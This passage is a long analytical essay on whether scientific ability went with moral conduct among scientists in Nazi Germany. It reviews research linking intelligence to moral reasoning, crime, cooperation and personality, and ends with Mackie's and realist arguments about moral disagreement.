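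Konrad Lorenz joined the Nazi Party soon after Germany annexed Austria. The chemist Max Perutz writes in Times Higher Education's *Unseeded players* (1996) that Lorenz called for a scientific race policy and the elimination of "ethnically inferior" people. Forty years later Lorenz said he had been naive and had not realised that "elimination" meant murder. He shared his Nobel Prize with Karl von Frisch and Nikolaas Tinbergen, who also studied animal behaviour. Nazi students and teachers attacked Frisch because he could not prove that one grandmother was "Aryan". Tinbergen spent two years in a German hostage camp in the Netherlands after he and colleagues at Leiden protested against the treatment of Jewish professors. Frisch's ancestry made him a target whatever he thought of the regime, so Tinbergen is the better comparison with Lorenz.

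The mathematicians Oswald Teichmüller and Ludwig Bieberbach were both gifted. Teichmüller joined the Nazi Party as an 18-year-old student at Göttingen, and two years later he led a boycott of lectures by Edmund Landau, who was Jewish. By the time he died in the war, aged 30, he had founded a branch of geometry that is now named after him. Bieberbach had made a conjecture in 1916 that took other mathematicians almost seventy years to prove. He praised the boycott, argued that different races do mathematics in different styles, and founded a journal to promote the German style.

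### "Aryan physics"

Lenard and Stark claimed that relativity and the abstract mathematics of modern theory were products of a Jewish way of thinking, and that Germans preferred a physics they could visualise. Both had publicly supported Hitler when his prospects looked poor. In 1933 Stark gained control of the national physics laboratory, and he soon also headed the country's main research fund. He had lost the fund by 1936 and the laboratory by 1939. Deichmann (2020), in *Science and political ideology*, adds that the party officially restored the reputation of theoretical physics in 1940.

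The campaign supports Aaronson in one way. It was the work of a small clique, and its other supporters were mostly young lecturers and Nazi students. Most leading physicists knew it was nonsense, largely because of their training in physics.

But someone could reject "Aryan physics" and still accept much of Nazism. The engineer Ludwig Prandtl defended Heisenberg in a letter to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, but in the same letter he mocked Jewish researchers he considered inferior for their "Talmud-wares". In a 1942 memorandum, Carl Ramsauer, the president of the physicists' society, told the government that German physics was falling behind American physics and asked for more support for theory. He also called the struggle against "the Jew Einstein" justified, though he may have chosen these words to win over his readers. Several active party members in the society had nothing to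 do with Lenard and Stark's campaign, and Ramsauer picked one party member as his deputy because the man had defended theoretical physics.

Aaronson names two first-rate scientists who were Nazis, but there were clearly more. Seven of the ten men in the table joined the party, and four of those seven won Nobel Prizes. As Aaronson could reply, Lenard and Stark were resentful men whose best work was at least twenty years old by 1933, but a fair test has to rank the scientists before it looks at their politics. If we rate a man lower as a scientist because he was a Nazi, we will inevitably find that the Nazis were second-rate scientists.

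### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933 the government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most scientists outside industry. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal, although men who had fought at the front in the First World War could keep their posts until 1935.

Deichmann estimates that chemistry lost 25% of its university teachers and institute researchers, while biochemistry and mathematics each lost about a third. For biology she gives 8%, though her earlier book on biologists gave 13%. Physics lost between 16% and 25%, according to a Minnesota Daily report on a talk she gave in 1997. These differences depend mainly on how many Jews each field had employed. Tübingen had one of the country's lowest dismissal rates, and in 1935 the botanist Ernst Lehmann explained that his university had always known how to keep Jewish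 professors away.

Deichmann (1999), in *The expulsion of jewish chemists and biochemists from academia in Nazi Germany*, reports that colleagues did not react publicly to the dismissals. When antisemites campaigned at German universities in the nineteenth century, liberal scholars, including prominent chemists, opposed them. The chemists of 1933 were presumably no less intelligent than their predecessors, so a difference in intelligence can't explain why they kept quiet. They were in more danger, since Hitler's government was already putting opponents in camps. Even so, Laue's speech in Würzburg suggests that a famous scientist could say more than most of them did.

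Deichmann gives three reasons for the silence. Most scientists were civil servants, and the dismissals were legal, so they obeyed. Younger colleagues, many of them in Nazi organisations, benefited by quickly filling the vacant posts. Antisemitism was also strong among younger staff and especially students, although established professors had seldom shown it openly before 1933.

Some may also have thought protest was useless. Franck resigned in public and Born left quietly, but Walker notes that neither approach had any effect, because competent physicists were always ready to fill the vacancies. A professor who foresaw this could have detested the law and still decided not to resign. But expecting a protest to fail is no reason to withhold sympathy from a friend, and Deichmann found hardly any private protests or signs of compassion either.

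Scientific societies also differed. The professional organisations of chemists, engineers and mathematicians forced out their Jewish members in the regime's first years, whereas the physicists' society waited until 1938. Its president, the Nobel laureate Peter Debye, then wrote to the members asking the Jews among them to resign, and signed the letter "Heil Hitler". Hoffmann and Walker think the government put less pressure on the society because it mattered little to Nazi science policy, so the delay may not mean that physicists were more principled.

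### How many scientists joined the party

For her book *Biologists under Hitler*, Deichmann sampled 445 biologists. Of those who stayed in Germany, 53.2% joined the Nazi Party, according to a review in H-Net (1996), an online network of scholars. Unlike a list of famous names, her sample includes the biologists who did not join.

The reviewer says that the proportion was similar in psychology and higher in medicine, but figures for doctors vary. Historians often quote about 45% for German physicians as a whole, which would put them below the biologists. Gedenkstätte Steinhof, a memorial in Vienna to the victims of Nazi medicine, gives 34.6% for physicians in Austria in *nazi networks and eugenic networks*.

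The general public joined the Nazi Party much less often than biologists did. By 1945 the party had about 8.5 million members in a country of roughly 80 million, or perhaps 15% of adults. Most members were men, as were most biologists, and probably about a quarter of adult men belonged. Biologists were therefore about twice as likely to join as men in general.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence strongly protected people from Nazism. Suppose the biologists averaged two standard deviations above the public in ability, and the correlation between ability and willingness to join was −0.3. If a quarter of all men joined, the bell-curve arithmetic used for earlier examples gives an expected rate of only about 9% among the biologists. The real figure was almost six times as high. Ability may still have made people less willing to join, but if so, something else about being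 a biologist in Germany outweighed that effect.

Aaronson's claim, however, is about differences among scientists, and the overall rate does not show whether the best biologists joined less often than the rest. Nazi academics could have been mostly mediocre, as he says, even if quality made no difference to who joined. About 400 of Deichmann's biologists stayed, and about 213 of them joined. If we call the top tenth first-rate and assume that quality and membership were unrelated, about 21 of the 40 first-rate biologists would have joined, and 192 of the 213 members, or 90%, would still have been outside the top tenth. The membership figures would support Aaronson only if far fewer than 21 of the top 40 had joined.

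To check this, a historian could rank the biologists by how often other scientists cited their work before 1933, then look up each name in the party's membership files. The more general evidence is mixed. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* (2025) describes how the regime chose university leaders for loyalty over academic qualifications, and often chose badly as a result. That fits Aaronson's picture of second-raters who rose through the party. But Perutz writes in a Times Higher Education review that funding for biological research still depended largely on scientific quality. He also calls Richard Kuhn, another Nobel laureate in chemistry, a Nazi.

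### Why people left

Deichmann compared published articles and found that the scientists who left Germany were on the whole more successful than those who stayed. According to the Minnesota Daily, she also found that virtually all of those who left did so because they had Jewish ancestry, and that only a handful resigned in protest or left for purely political reasons. The law singled them out because of their grandparents, regardless of what they thought of Hitler, so their greater success doesn't prove that the ablest people rejected Nazism. As a reader called Quill wrote under Aaronson's post, wanting freedom or safety doesn't necessarily make someone more moral.

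We cannot know how the expelled scientists would have behaved if the Nazis had persecuted only other people. Most German Jews identified with the German nation, and Haber had made poison gas for Germany. Some of those who left under the racial laws did show courage. Haber and Franck could have kept their own posts for a time because they had served in the First World War, but both resigned.

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger is better evidence, since he was not Jewish and gave up his chair in Berlin voluntarily. Even he did not leave in open protest. Klaus Hentschel, a German historian of physics, said the hardest thing for his generation to accept was that there were so few people like Schrödinger.

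### Why people joined

Party membership is just as poor a measure of belief. According to the review of Deichmann's book, biologists seem to have joined for the same reason as members of other learned professions, to advance their careers. In *The Perils of Professionalism*, Jarausch (2012) describes the pressures on lawyers, teachers and engineers. Before 1933 the universities produced more graduates than the professions could absorb, and the Depression had cut officials' salaries by a third to a half. Many professionals hoped that a Nazi government would restore their incomes and status, and young men gained when it removed Jewish competitors.

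Joining the Nazi party was a choice, though. Scientists often had to belong to a Nazi professional organisation to keep working, but H-Net's reviewer notes that they did not have to join the party itself, and that party membership seems to have mattered less after 1937. A biologist who thought the party's racial ideas absurd but joined to get a professorship had sound moral judgement but weak moral motivation. His membership would still count against the view that intelligence leads to good conduct, but it would be little evidence of whether intelligence helps people recognise what is wrong.

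In 1937 the entomologist Karl Friederichs called ecology "the doctrine of blood and soil", using a Nazi slogan about race and farmland. Deichmann thinks that biologists who wrote such propaganda did so partly from opportunism and partly because they believed it.

Career incentives also complicate any comparison between first-rate and second-rate scientists. If research money followed quality, gifted biologists had less to gain from joining the Nazi Party than mediocre ones, which would partly explain a lower membership rate among the best.

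Age is a similar problem because scientists usually become eminent late in life. Planck and Hilbert, Aaronson's two examples of first-rate men who despised Hitler, were both over 70 in 1933 and had retired from their chairs. Jordan, Butenandt and Lorenz were about 30, and Teichmüller was 19. The older men had secure reputations and had grown up in a different Germany. Lenard and Stark show that age did not guarantee opposition to Hitler, but a fair study would still compare able and less able scientists of the same age.

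### What survives of each side's case

A weaker version of Aaronson's claim about countries holds up. Germany lost much of its talent because of its racial policy. Biochemistry, for example, lost several past or future Nobel laureates. But most of the refugees left because Germany expelled them, and they went wherever someone would take them. Turkey, then a one-party state, gave some of them professorships.

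Aaronson's claim about individuals is weaker. The best physicists mostly saw through "Aryan physics", and Planck, Laue and Heisenberg never joined the party. But scientists who despised Nazi ideas seldom opposed the regime. In 1945 Meitner wrote to Otto Hahn, her former colleague in Berlin, that he and the others had all worked for Nazi Germany without even attempting passive resistance. She granted that they had occasionally helped a person in distress, but thought they did so to ease their consciences. By her account, these able men failed at the kind of moral decision that Aaronson thinks intelligence improves.

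The opposite claim, that intelligence and morality were unrelated in Nazi Germany, also goes further than the evidence. Jordan and Teichmüller prove that a brilliant scientist could be a committed Nazi, but Aaronson never denied this. The 53.2% figure includes an unknown number of people who joined the party without believing in its aims, so it cannot show that able people found those aims as attractive as others did.

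In 1947 the geneticist Hermann Muller asked a colleague who was about to visit Germany to find out which German geneticists had never voluntarily helped the regime. He wanted the names for a committee that sent aid to geneticists abroad, because many members did not want their money to go to collaborators. A complete list of that kind, with a politically neutral measure of each person's scientific quality, would be better evidence than party membership, because it would distinguish non-members who kept their distance from those who served the regime.

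## Measured links between ability, moral judgement and conduct

Nobody has scored a complete list of scientists for both ability and conduct. Psychologists, criminologists and economists have measured both in other groups, including European royalty and Swedish conscripts. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as moral.

### Ratings of European royalty

The American biologist Frederick Adams Woods published a statistical study of European royal families in 1906. He searched biographical dictionaries for everyone related to them by blood, and graded 832 people from 1 to 10 for both intellect and morals (McCann and Fiorito, 2025, *An “American Galton”*). Woods was a eugenicist who wanted to show that heredity matters more than upbringing. He complained that Francis Galton, in his work on hereditary genius, had no system for choosing eminent men and seemed to prefer those with eminent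 relatives. Woods thought he had avoided this problem by including every relative he could find information about.

Woods's grades are the weak point. He based them on the adjectives that biographers used, as Asdell (1948) notes, so both grades came from the same books and the same man. Woods took the grades' rough fit to a bell curve as a sign that they were correct, but a bell curve shows only how many people received each grade, not whether the right people received it. *A Study in Heredity*, the Spectator's review of his book, compared averaging such qualities to looking for a common denominator for four shillings and four o'clock.

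A rater who admires someone's mind may also think better of his character. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem, now called the halo effect, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Army officers had rated their men separately for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings for physique correlated at 0.31 with those for intelligence and at 0.28 with those for character. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high and too even to be real, and concluded that the officers had let their general impression of each man influence every rating.

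Suppose that a general impression of each person accounts for 30% of the variation in Woods's grades for intellect and 30% of the variation in his grades for morals. The two sets of grades would then correlate at 0.30 even if intellect and morality were unrelated. Using separate graders for intellect and morals would help only if they read different sources, because the biographers had general impressions too. They could easily have described a king who lost a war as both foolish and wicked.

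Upbringing could also produce a correlation. A well-run court might give a prince both a good tutor and a good example, improving his intellect and his morals without either affecting the other. Woods admitted that princes with the best relatives tended to grow up at the best courts, and that he could not separate heredity from environment in forming morals, but he still concluded that heredity accounts for more than half of morality. The statistician Udny Yule, whom McCann and Fiorito quote, called Woods's opinion of the unimportance of environment "extreme and untenable".

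In 1936 Thorndike applied Woods's approach to rulers and found that intellect and morality tended to go together. He knew about halo effects well, but he still depended on what historians had written. Rulers are also an unusual group in which to study morality. Of 354 monarchs in Woods's data, 143 rated above average, yet powerful rulers have murdered their parents, brothers and wives far more often than their subjects have, because murder could gain them a throne and they usually had no court to fear.

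### The first reviews of the evidence

Chassell's *The relation between morality and intellect* (1935) is a long review of studies of ordinary people from psychology, criminology and sociology. Most of the correlations were positive but low, commonly between about 0.1 and 0.4. They came from character tests, teachers' ratings and comparisons of delinquents with other children, so some had the same weakness as Woods's grades.

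The Scottish educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson took up the question in a lecture in October 1936, partly in reply to the Nazis' contempt for reason. He granted that there had been "criminals of genius" and many good men of moderate intelligence. But he thought intellect and good character were positively correlated, because self-control and tolerance mostly go with intellect. He also thought schools should teach children to see the truth clearly rather than try to train their characters directly, which he regarded as indoctrination.

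Thomson's evidence came from a book by William Bagley, who compared American states, and from the army test scores of immigrants from different countries. Deary, Lawn and colleagues (2009), who reprinted the lecture in *Intelligence and Civilisation*, call this evidence weak at best. A richer state may have better schools, higher test scores and less crime, even if the abler people there behave no better than their neighbours. Thomson said only that Bagley's figures linked character to "intelligence or education or both".

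### Moral reasoning

Researchers often measure moral judgement with the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s. It presents six dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs. For each dilemma, the respondent reads twelve considerations and ranks the four most important, which receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Some considerations appeal to self-interest, some to law and social order, and others to principles that could justify or criticise a law. The main score is the percentage of the 60 available points that go to the last type, so someone who gives them 24 points scores 40. The score does not depend on whether the respondent thinks the man should steal the drug.

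Scores on this test usually have a correlation of 0.2 to 0.5 with general or verbal ability, one of the strongest links found between intelligence and any measure of morality. Education raises them too. In Rest's early American samples, high-school students averaged about 32, college students about 42, and doctoral students in moral philosophy about 65.

The meaning of the scores is less clear. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) found that intellectually gifted adolescents scored higher than others of their age, but that verbal ability explained the difference. The test may partly measure whether someone can follow an abstract sentence about justice. Thoma, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) replied that the scores still predict other things, such as views on human rights, when verbal ability is controlled for. A low score may also reflect a conservative outlook rather than an inability to reason.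 When Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) asked students to answer the test as a political radical would, right-wing and moderate students scored higher than when they had answered for themselves. They could evidently recognise the "principled" answers but had not thought them the most important.

Zakharin and Bates (2025) measured moral values directly, with questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions concern several distinct matters, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In two samples of several hundred people each, those with higher ability tended to endorse the foundations less strongly, including care and fairness as well as loyalty and purity. Perhaps abler people trust their intuitions less and look for reasons. Or people with lower test scores may be more inclined to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which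 would make abler people score lower by comparison on every foundation, as happened here. In either case, choosing "agree" instead of "strongly agree" is not a reason to call someone less moral.

People who reason better about moral questions tend to behave better, but the link is moderate. Blasi (1980) reviewed 75 studies that compared people's moral reasoning with their behaviour, and 57 found a positive relation. In a meta-analysis of 50 studies, Stams, Brugman and colleagues (2006) found that juvenile delinquents scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower on moral judgement than other young people. But if ability influenced conduct only through moral reasoning, ability and conduct would be weakly related. For example, if ability correlated at 0.35 with moral reasoning, and moral reasoning at 0.3 with conduct, ability and conduct would correlate at only about 0.1.

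### Crime

Early studies of intelligence and crime greatly exaggerated the link. Sutherland's *Mental Deficiency and Crime* (1931) surveyed about 350 American studies that had tested some 175,000 offenders. In one of the earlier studies, listed by the psychologist Henry Goddard in 1913, 89% of the offenders were diagnosed as "feebleminded", the term then used for people with intellectual disabilities. Sutherland showed that the proportion had fallen steadily since. Offenders are very unlikely to have become that much more intelligent in under twenty years, so most of the change must have come from the tests and the standards for judging them. The early testers also lacked a proper comparison group. When Sutherland compared offenders with army draftees, the two groups had nearly the same average scores, according to Open Oregon's *4.5 Crime and Intelligence*, a criminology textbook.

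Better data again showed a link between lower IQ and crime, but a smaller one. The reference article *Intelligence and Crime* puts the average IQ of offenders 8 to 10 points below that of other people, and the correlation between IQ and offending at about −0.20. One of its main examples is Terrie Moffitt and colleagues' study of 4,552 Danish men born at the end of the Second World War. All the men had taken an army intelligence test, so the researchers did not have to rely on prisoners.

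Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015) used the same method with more than 21,000 Finnish men born in 1987. They compared scores on the army's tests of verbal, mathematical and spatial ability with official crime records. Offending fell as scores rose, and the pattern was mostly linear, which suggests that the link is not confined to men with very low scores. Even this cohort is incomplete, because men who never did military service have no scores, and they may include a disproportionate number of offenders.

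Poverty might explain the link between ability and crime, since poor children may do worse on tests and also be more likely to break the law. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) tested this with the records of 700,514 Swedish men. They assumed that men's tendency to commit violent crime follows a bell curve and that those above a threshold are convicted. For each additional standard deviation of ability, this tendency was 0.19 standard deviations lower, or 0.18 after they allowed for the family's income and social position. Between full brothers, who usually share a home, a neighbourhood and many of their genes, the difference was 0.10. So something that brothers share accounts for a good part of the link, but most of that part is not explained by the usual measures of poverty.

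These coefficients are easier to interpret as conviction rates. If 5% of all men are convicted of a violent crime, the coefficient of 0.19 implies a rate of about 2% among men with an IQ of 130. If only the part of the association found between brothers reflects an effect of ability, the rate would be about 3.2%. Either reduction would matter a great deal to a police force. But most men with an average IQ also have no such conviction, so little can be inferred about a person's intelligence from a clean record.

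Detection could also contribute to the link between lower IQ and delinquency, because clever offenders may be better at avoiding arrest. Moffitt and Silva (1988) examined this in New Zealand adolescents who had reported their own offences in confidence. Offenders whom the police had caught had about the same IQ scores as those who had not been caught, and both groups scored below the adolescents who reported little or no offending. This counts against detection as the main explanation for the link in ordinary delinquency. It is weaker evidence about fraud or tax evasion, in which planning and technical knowledge may do more to hide the crime.

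Self-control is harder to separate from ability. Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues (2011) followed about 1,000 New Zealand children to the age of 32. Among the fifth with the least self-control in childhood, 43% had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. Self-control still predicted convictions after the researchers allowed for intelligence and family background. Some of the apparent effect of ability may therefore come from self-control, a related trait.

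School may also be part of the explanation. Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber (1993) studied 430 boys in Pittsburgh and found that failure at school explained much of the link between low scores and delinquency among black boys but not among white boys. If children with low scores turn to crime because they fail at school and give up on it, a different kind of school might weaken the link without changing anyone's intelligence.

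Crime records also measure obedience to the law, which is not always good conduct. Fritz Haber broke no German law by releasing chlorine at Ypres, and the professors who said nothing about the dismissals of 1933 were obeying the law, but someone who hid a Jewish colleague in 1943 was committing a crime. The Swedish and Finnish figures come from democracies where most violent crimes are plainly wrong, so they can't be assumed to hold in a country where the government commits the worst acts.

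### Cooperation

Economists have also studied whether people cooperate when each could gain by cheating the other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students a timed visual-pattern reasoning test, then split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them the basis for the split. In the main experiment, the students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others in their own group.

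In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate or defect. They got 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When a match ended, each player started another with a new partner.

In a single round, defecting always earns more points, 50 rather than 48 if the other player cooperates and 25 rather than 12 if the other player defects. But a match lasts four rounds on average, so two players who cooperate throughout can each expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. If one of them defects at the start and the other responds by defecting for the rest of the match, the first defector can expect 50 points and then 25 in each of three further rounds, a total of 125. Defecting gains him 2 points in the first round but loses him 23 in every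 later round.

At first, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. Over later matches, cooperation rose steadily in the higher-scoring groups until nearly everyone was cooperating, while the lower-scoring groups settled at a much lower level. The abler students seem to have learned faster how much they could gain by cooperating. If they had simply been kinder, they should have cooperated more from the first match. Lower-scoring players also more often defected against a partner who had just cooperated, which looks like a failure to stick to a profitable plan.

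The researchers then reduced the chance of another round to 50%, so that a match lasted two rounds on average. Mutual cooperation was now worth 96 points and immediate defection 75. Cooperation still earned more if the partner could be trusted, but by a much smaller margin, and the higher-scoring groups also cooperated far less often in these sessions. In other games, where players did not have to give up an immediate gain for a later one, ability made little difference. Proto and colleagues also grouped players by agreeableness and by conscientiousness. The more agreeable and the more conscientious groups cooperated more, but the difference soon faded.

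An older comparison agrees with these results. Jones (2008) collected 36 prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percentage points more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average SAT score. But universities also differ in many other ways, including how well their students know one another. The experiments by Proto and colleagues are more convincing because all the students came from the same place.

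Whether such cooperation is moral depends on how it affects everyone else. Two shops that keep their prices high, each trusting the other not to undercut it, are playing the same game, and their customers pay more as a result. The engineers who built Hitler's rockets must also have cooperated very well, and those rockets were built to kill people.

### Character

Personality questionnaires offer a more direct way to test whether abler people care more about others. The most relevant trait is agreeableness, a tendency to be kind, trusting and considerate. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) combined studies with more than 160,000 participants. Among the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, openness to experience had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20, followed by neuroticism at −0.09. The correlation was close to zero for agreeableness and for honesty-humility,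 a trait in another questionnaire that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed.

These questionnaires record how people describe themselves. Abler people may see more easily which answers look good, which would produce a positive correlation even if they were no kinder than others. Agreeableness still shows a correlation near zero, so brilliant people are unlikely to be much kinder than others. Abler people may also judge themselves more harshly, which would hide a real difference. Testing this would require asking their friends, whose ratings could be biased by halo effects.

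There is also little support for the idea of the "evil genius". O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) reviewed research on the "dark triad" of narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsive behaviour). None of the three had more than a trivial correlation with intelligence. In a later meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) found that intelligence had correlations of −0.07 with psychopathy, −0.11 with conduct problems and −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends heavily on repeated lawbreaking. All three correlations are small, though the link is somewhat stronger for measures of what people have done than for measures of how callous they are.

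Paulhus and Dubois (2015) combined studies of students and found that more able students cheated less. This does not necessarily mean they were more honest, because a student who already knows the answers gains little by copying. To compare the honesty of strong and weak students, a researcher would have to offer both groups a reward that they wanted equally and could not earn through ability.

### The top of the range

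Most of these studies have few participants as able as the scientists in the dispute, so it matters whether the links also hold among the most able people. The psychologist Leta Hollingworth's *Gifted Children* (1926) has a chapter on character that discusses both formal tests and ratings by teachers and parents. Tests matter here because the halo effect can bias a teacher's opinion of a bright pupil, just as it can bias a biographer's opinion of a king.

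Lewis Terman tested gifted children in California on traits such as boasting and trustworthiness, and most of them did better than the average child of their age. He and his colleagues followed about 1,500 of the children into adulthood and found that only a handful had been to prison. But the children came mostly from comfortable families, which would have kept many of them out of trouble anyway, and they knew they were in a famous study of gifted people.

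The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, found even abler children by giving twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the mathematics test meant for university applicants. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) surveyed 1,650 of its members four decades later and found that they were far more likely than the general population to have become professors, senior executives or inventors. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) found that, within the top 1% of ability, the top quarter earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter, so there is no general threshold above which extra ability stops making a difference. These follow-ups measured careers, family life and values, but did not test whether the ablest members behaved more ethically than the rest.

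Such a test would need a large sample. If ability and a moral score correlated at 0.3 in the whole population, range restriction would reduce the correlation to about 0.1 within the top 1% of ability.

The criminologist James Oleson (2016) is one of the few researchers to have asked very able adults about their crimes. He compared 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 with 756 people who had lower scores, and the high-IQ group reported more offences. This contradicts the Finnish pattern, but it probably doesn't mean that crime suddenly rises among geniuses. The high-IQ participants belonged to a society for people with extreme test scores, and people who join one and volunteer to describe their crimes may be unusual in other ways. Many of the offences were also minor ones that would seldom appear in court records. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the linear trend among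 the conscripts continues up to people like John von Neumann.

### Reasoning, concern and prudence

The table gives the main estimates. Positive figures mean that abler people score higher on the outcome named in the first column.

| Outcome | Source of the estimate | Link with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Principled moral reasoning | Studies with the Defining Issues Test | r between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Preferring a larger reward later | Shamosh and Gray | r = 0.23 |
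| Offending | *Intelligence and Crime* | r about −0.20 |
| Tendency to violent crime, all Swedish men | Frisell and colleagues | −0.19 SD per SD of ability |
| Tendency to violent crime, full brothers | Frisell and colleagues | −0.10 SD per SD of ability |
| Antisocial personality disorder | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | r = −0.13 |
| Psychopathy | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | r = −0.07 |
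| Agreeableness | Anglim and colleagues | r close to 0 |
| Cooperation in repeated games | Jones | 5 to 8 points more per 100 SAT points |

The estimates are not strictly comparable, because questionnaires, criminal records and choices in games contain different amounts of error. Even so, ability is more closely linked to how people reason about right and wrong than to how kind they are. This roughly fits Aaronson's distinction between kindliness and sound moral decisions. He was about right on kindliness, at least as far as questionnaires can measure it. The support is weaker on decisions, because the Defining Issues Test uses imaginary dilemmas in which the respondent has nothing at stake.

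The best evidence of concern for others comes from situations in which a person gains nothing by helping. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to share with a stranger who cannot respond and whom the player will never meet. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more intelligent people give more, and students who share a few pounds in a laboratory may not behave the same way with their savings. A small positive link between intelligence and concern for others is still possible, but nobody has shown a large one.

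Prudence explains much of the rest. Shamosh and Gray (2008) combined 24 studies in which people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and found that more intelligent people were more willing to wait. This is close to the skill Socrates thought the drinker lacked. Even if he doesn't care about anyone else, someone who thinks ahead has good reason to cooperate in the repeated game and, in a country with honest courts, not to steal or start fights.

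Whether an act is prudent depends on what other people reward and punish. Many of the German biologists who joined the Nazi Party to advance their careers had probably thought carefully about the decision.

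## What disagreement among able people says about ethics

Researchers who study ability and crime assume that violence and theft are wrong, and few readers object. Able scientists have disagreed about much harder questions, such as whether to bomb a city to end a war. Suppose the ablest people would still disagree about such questions after settling every relevant fact. This could be because there is a moral truth but great ability is not enough to find it, just as generations of able mathematicians failed to prove some theorems. It could also be because there is no moral truth, in which case a brilliant man who supports a cruel policy has not overlooked anything.

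### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that there was no moral truth to find. In *Ethics* (1977) he argued that people who call an act wrong are claiming to describe an objective fact, and that all such claims are false. One of his arguments starts from disagreement:

1. Moral codes differ widely between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society.
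2. People's ways of life explain these differences better than the theory that everyone perceives objective values, most of them very badly.
3. If we can explain people's moral beliefs without objective values, we have no good reason to believe in such values.
4. So we have no good reason to believe in objective values.

Mackie's example is monogamy. He thought people approve of it because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Scientists' opinions in autumn 1914 fit this pattern, since British and German professors each defended their own country's side in the war.

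Mackie does not state the third premise, but his argument needs something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that his explanation leaves open whether moral facts exist. Monogamy may be right even if people approve of it out of habit. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a shorter version of the argument, in which the best explanation of moral disagreement is that there are no objective moral facts. Mackie's example does not support a conclusion that strong. At most it removes one reason to believe in moral facts, and only if ways of life also explain the views that nearly everyone shares, such as that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children.

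Mackie acknowledged that scientists disagree too, but he said they do so because they are guessing from inadequate evidence. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift when he proposed it in 1912, for example, but accepted it in the 1960s after surveys of the sea floor. No survey could settle in the same way whether it was right to bomb Hiroshima. But more evidence does not always end a scientific dispute either. Physicists agree on the predictions of quantum mechanics but have argued for about a century over what it implies about reality. Few people conclude from this that there is no physical world to describe.

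### How realists explain disagreement

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can accept that people often disagree about ethics. Suppose that a moral question has a correct yes-or-no answer, and that able people find it 80% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them would still disagree 32% of the time, and a panel of five would be unanimous only about a third of the time. So if moral questions have answers but are hard, we should expect frequent disagreement.

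Realists also point to particular causes of error. Many moral disputes depend on facts, as when two people disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters murder. Von Neumann and Einstein likewise disagreed about how likely a war with the Soviet Union was. Self-interest is another cause, because people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau think this helps explain why people disagree more about ethics than about subjects in which they have less at stake. For example, a young German lecturer who hoped for a dismissed colleague's post in 1933 had a motive to find the dismissal acceptable.

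It is much harder to show that a moral disagreement would survive if people corrected all such errors. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tried to do so with research on white Southerners in the United States, who are more likely than white Northerners to think that an insult justifies violence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had traced this attitude to settlers from herding regions, where a man known for taking revenge was less likely to lose his cattle. Doris and his colleagues doubted that ignorance of any fact could explain the difference. They admitted that their conclusion was tentative, and a realist can reply that few people in either region had thought systematically about insults.

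But philosophers disagree about which influences are distorting. Some would include emotion, while others think that emotions help people notice what matters. If a realist may call an influence distorting simply because it leads to disagreement, no evidence could count against the claim that people free of distorting influences would agree.

### Agreement under better conditions

Two well-known moral realists have made claims about whether people would agree under ideal conditions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what is right depends on what people would want if they were fully rational. If fully rational people still wanted different things, there would be no moral facts of the sort he describes. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit thought that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully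 on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He had already written in 1984 that non-religious ethics was a young subject, so it was too early to conclude much from its failure to reach agreement.

The scientists met hardly any of Parfit's conditions. Felix Klein signed the German manifesto of 1914 without seeing the final text, and in 1948 Haldane was still treating the purges of Soviet biologists as rumours. In June 1945 Oppenheimer's panel gave its advice on using the atomic bomb five days after Franck's committee had finished its report. Most of these men were working for a government at war or had fled from one. Their disagreements are therefore very weak evidence of what fully informed and impartial people would think.

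Realists who make this point about disagreement have to apply it to agreement too. More than 4,000 German university teachers endorsed the declaration of October 1914, and nobody takes their agreement as evidence that they had discovered a moral truth.

Smith's own historical evidence is that people once disagreed about slavery as stubbornly as they now disagree about other moral questions, and that moral argument helped to end the dispute. Michael Huemer goes further and says that people abolished slavery because it was unjust. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but denies that this supports moral realism unless people changed their minds for good reasons. They may instead have been swayed by a gifted speaker or been afraid to stand out. A conquered people may also give up its moral views because it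 has lost the schools and institutions that sustained them.

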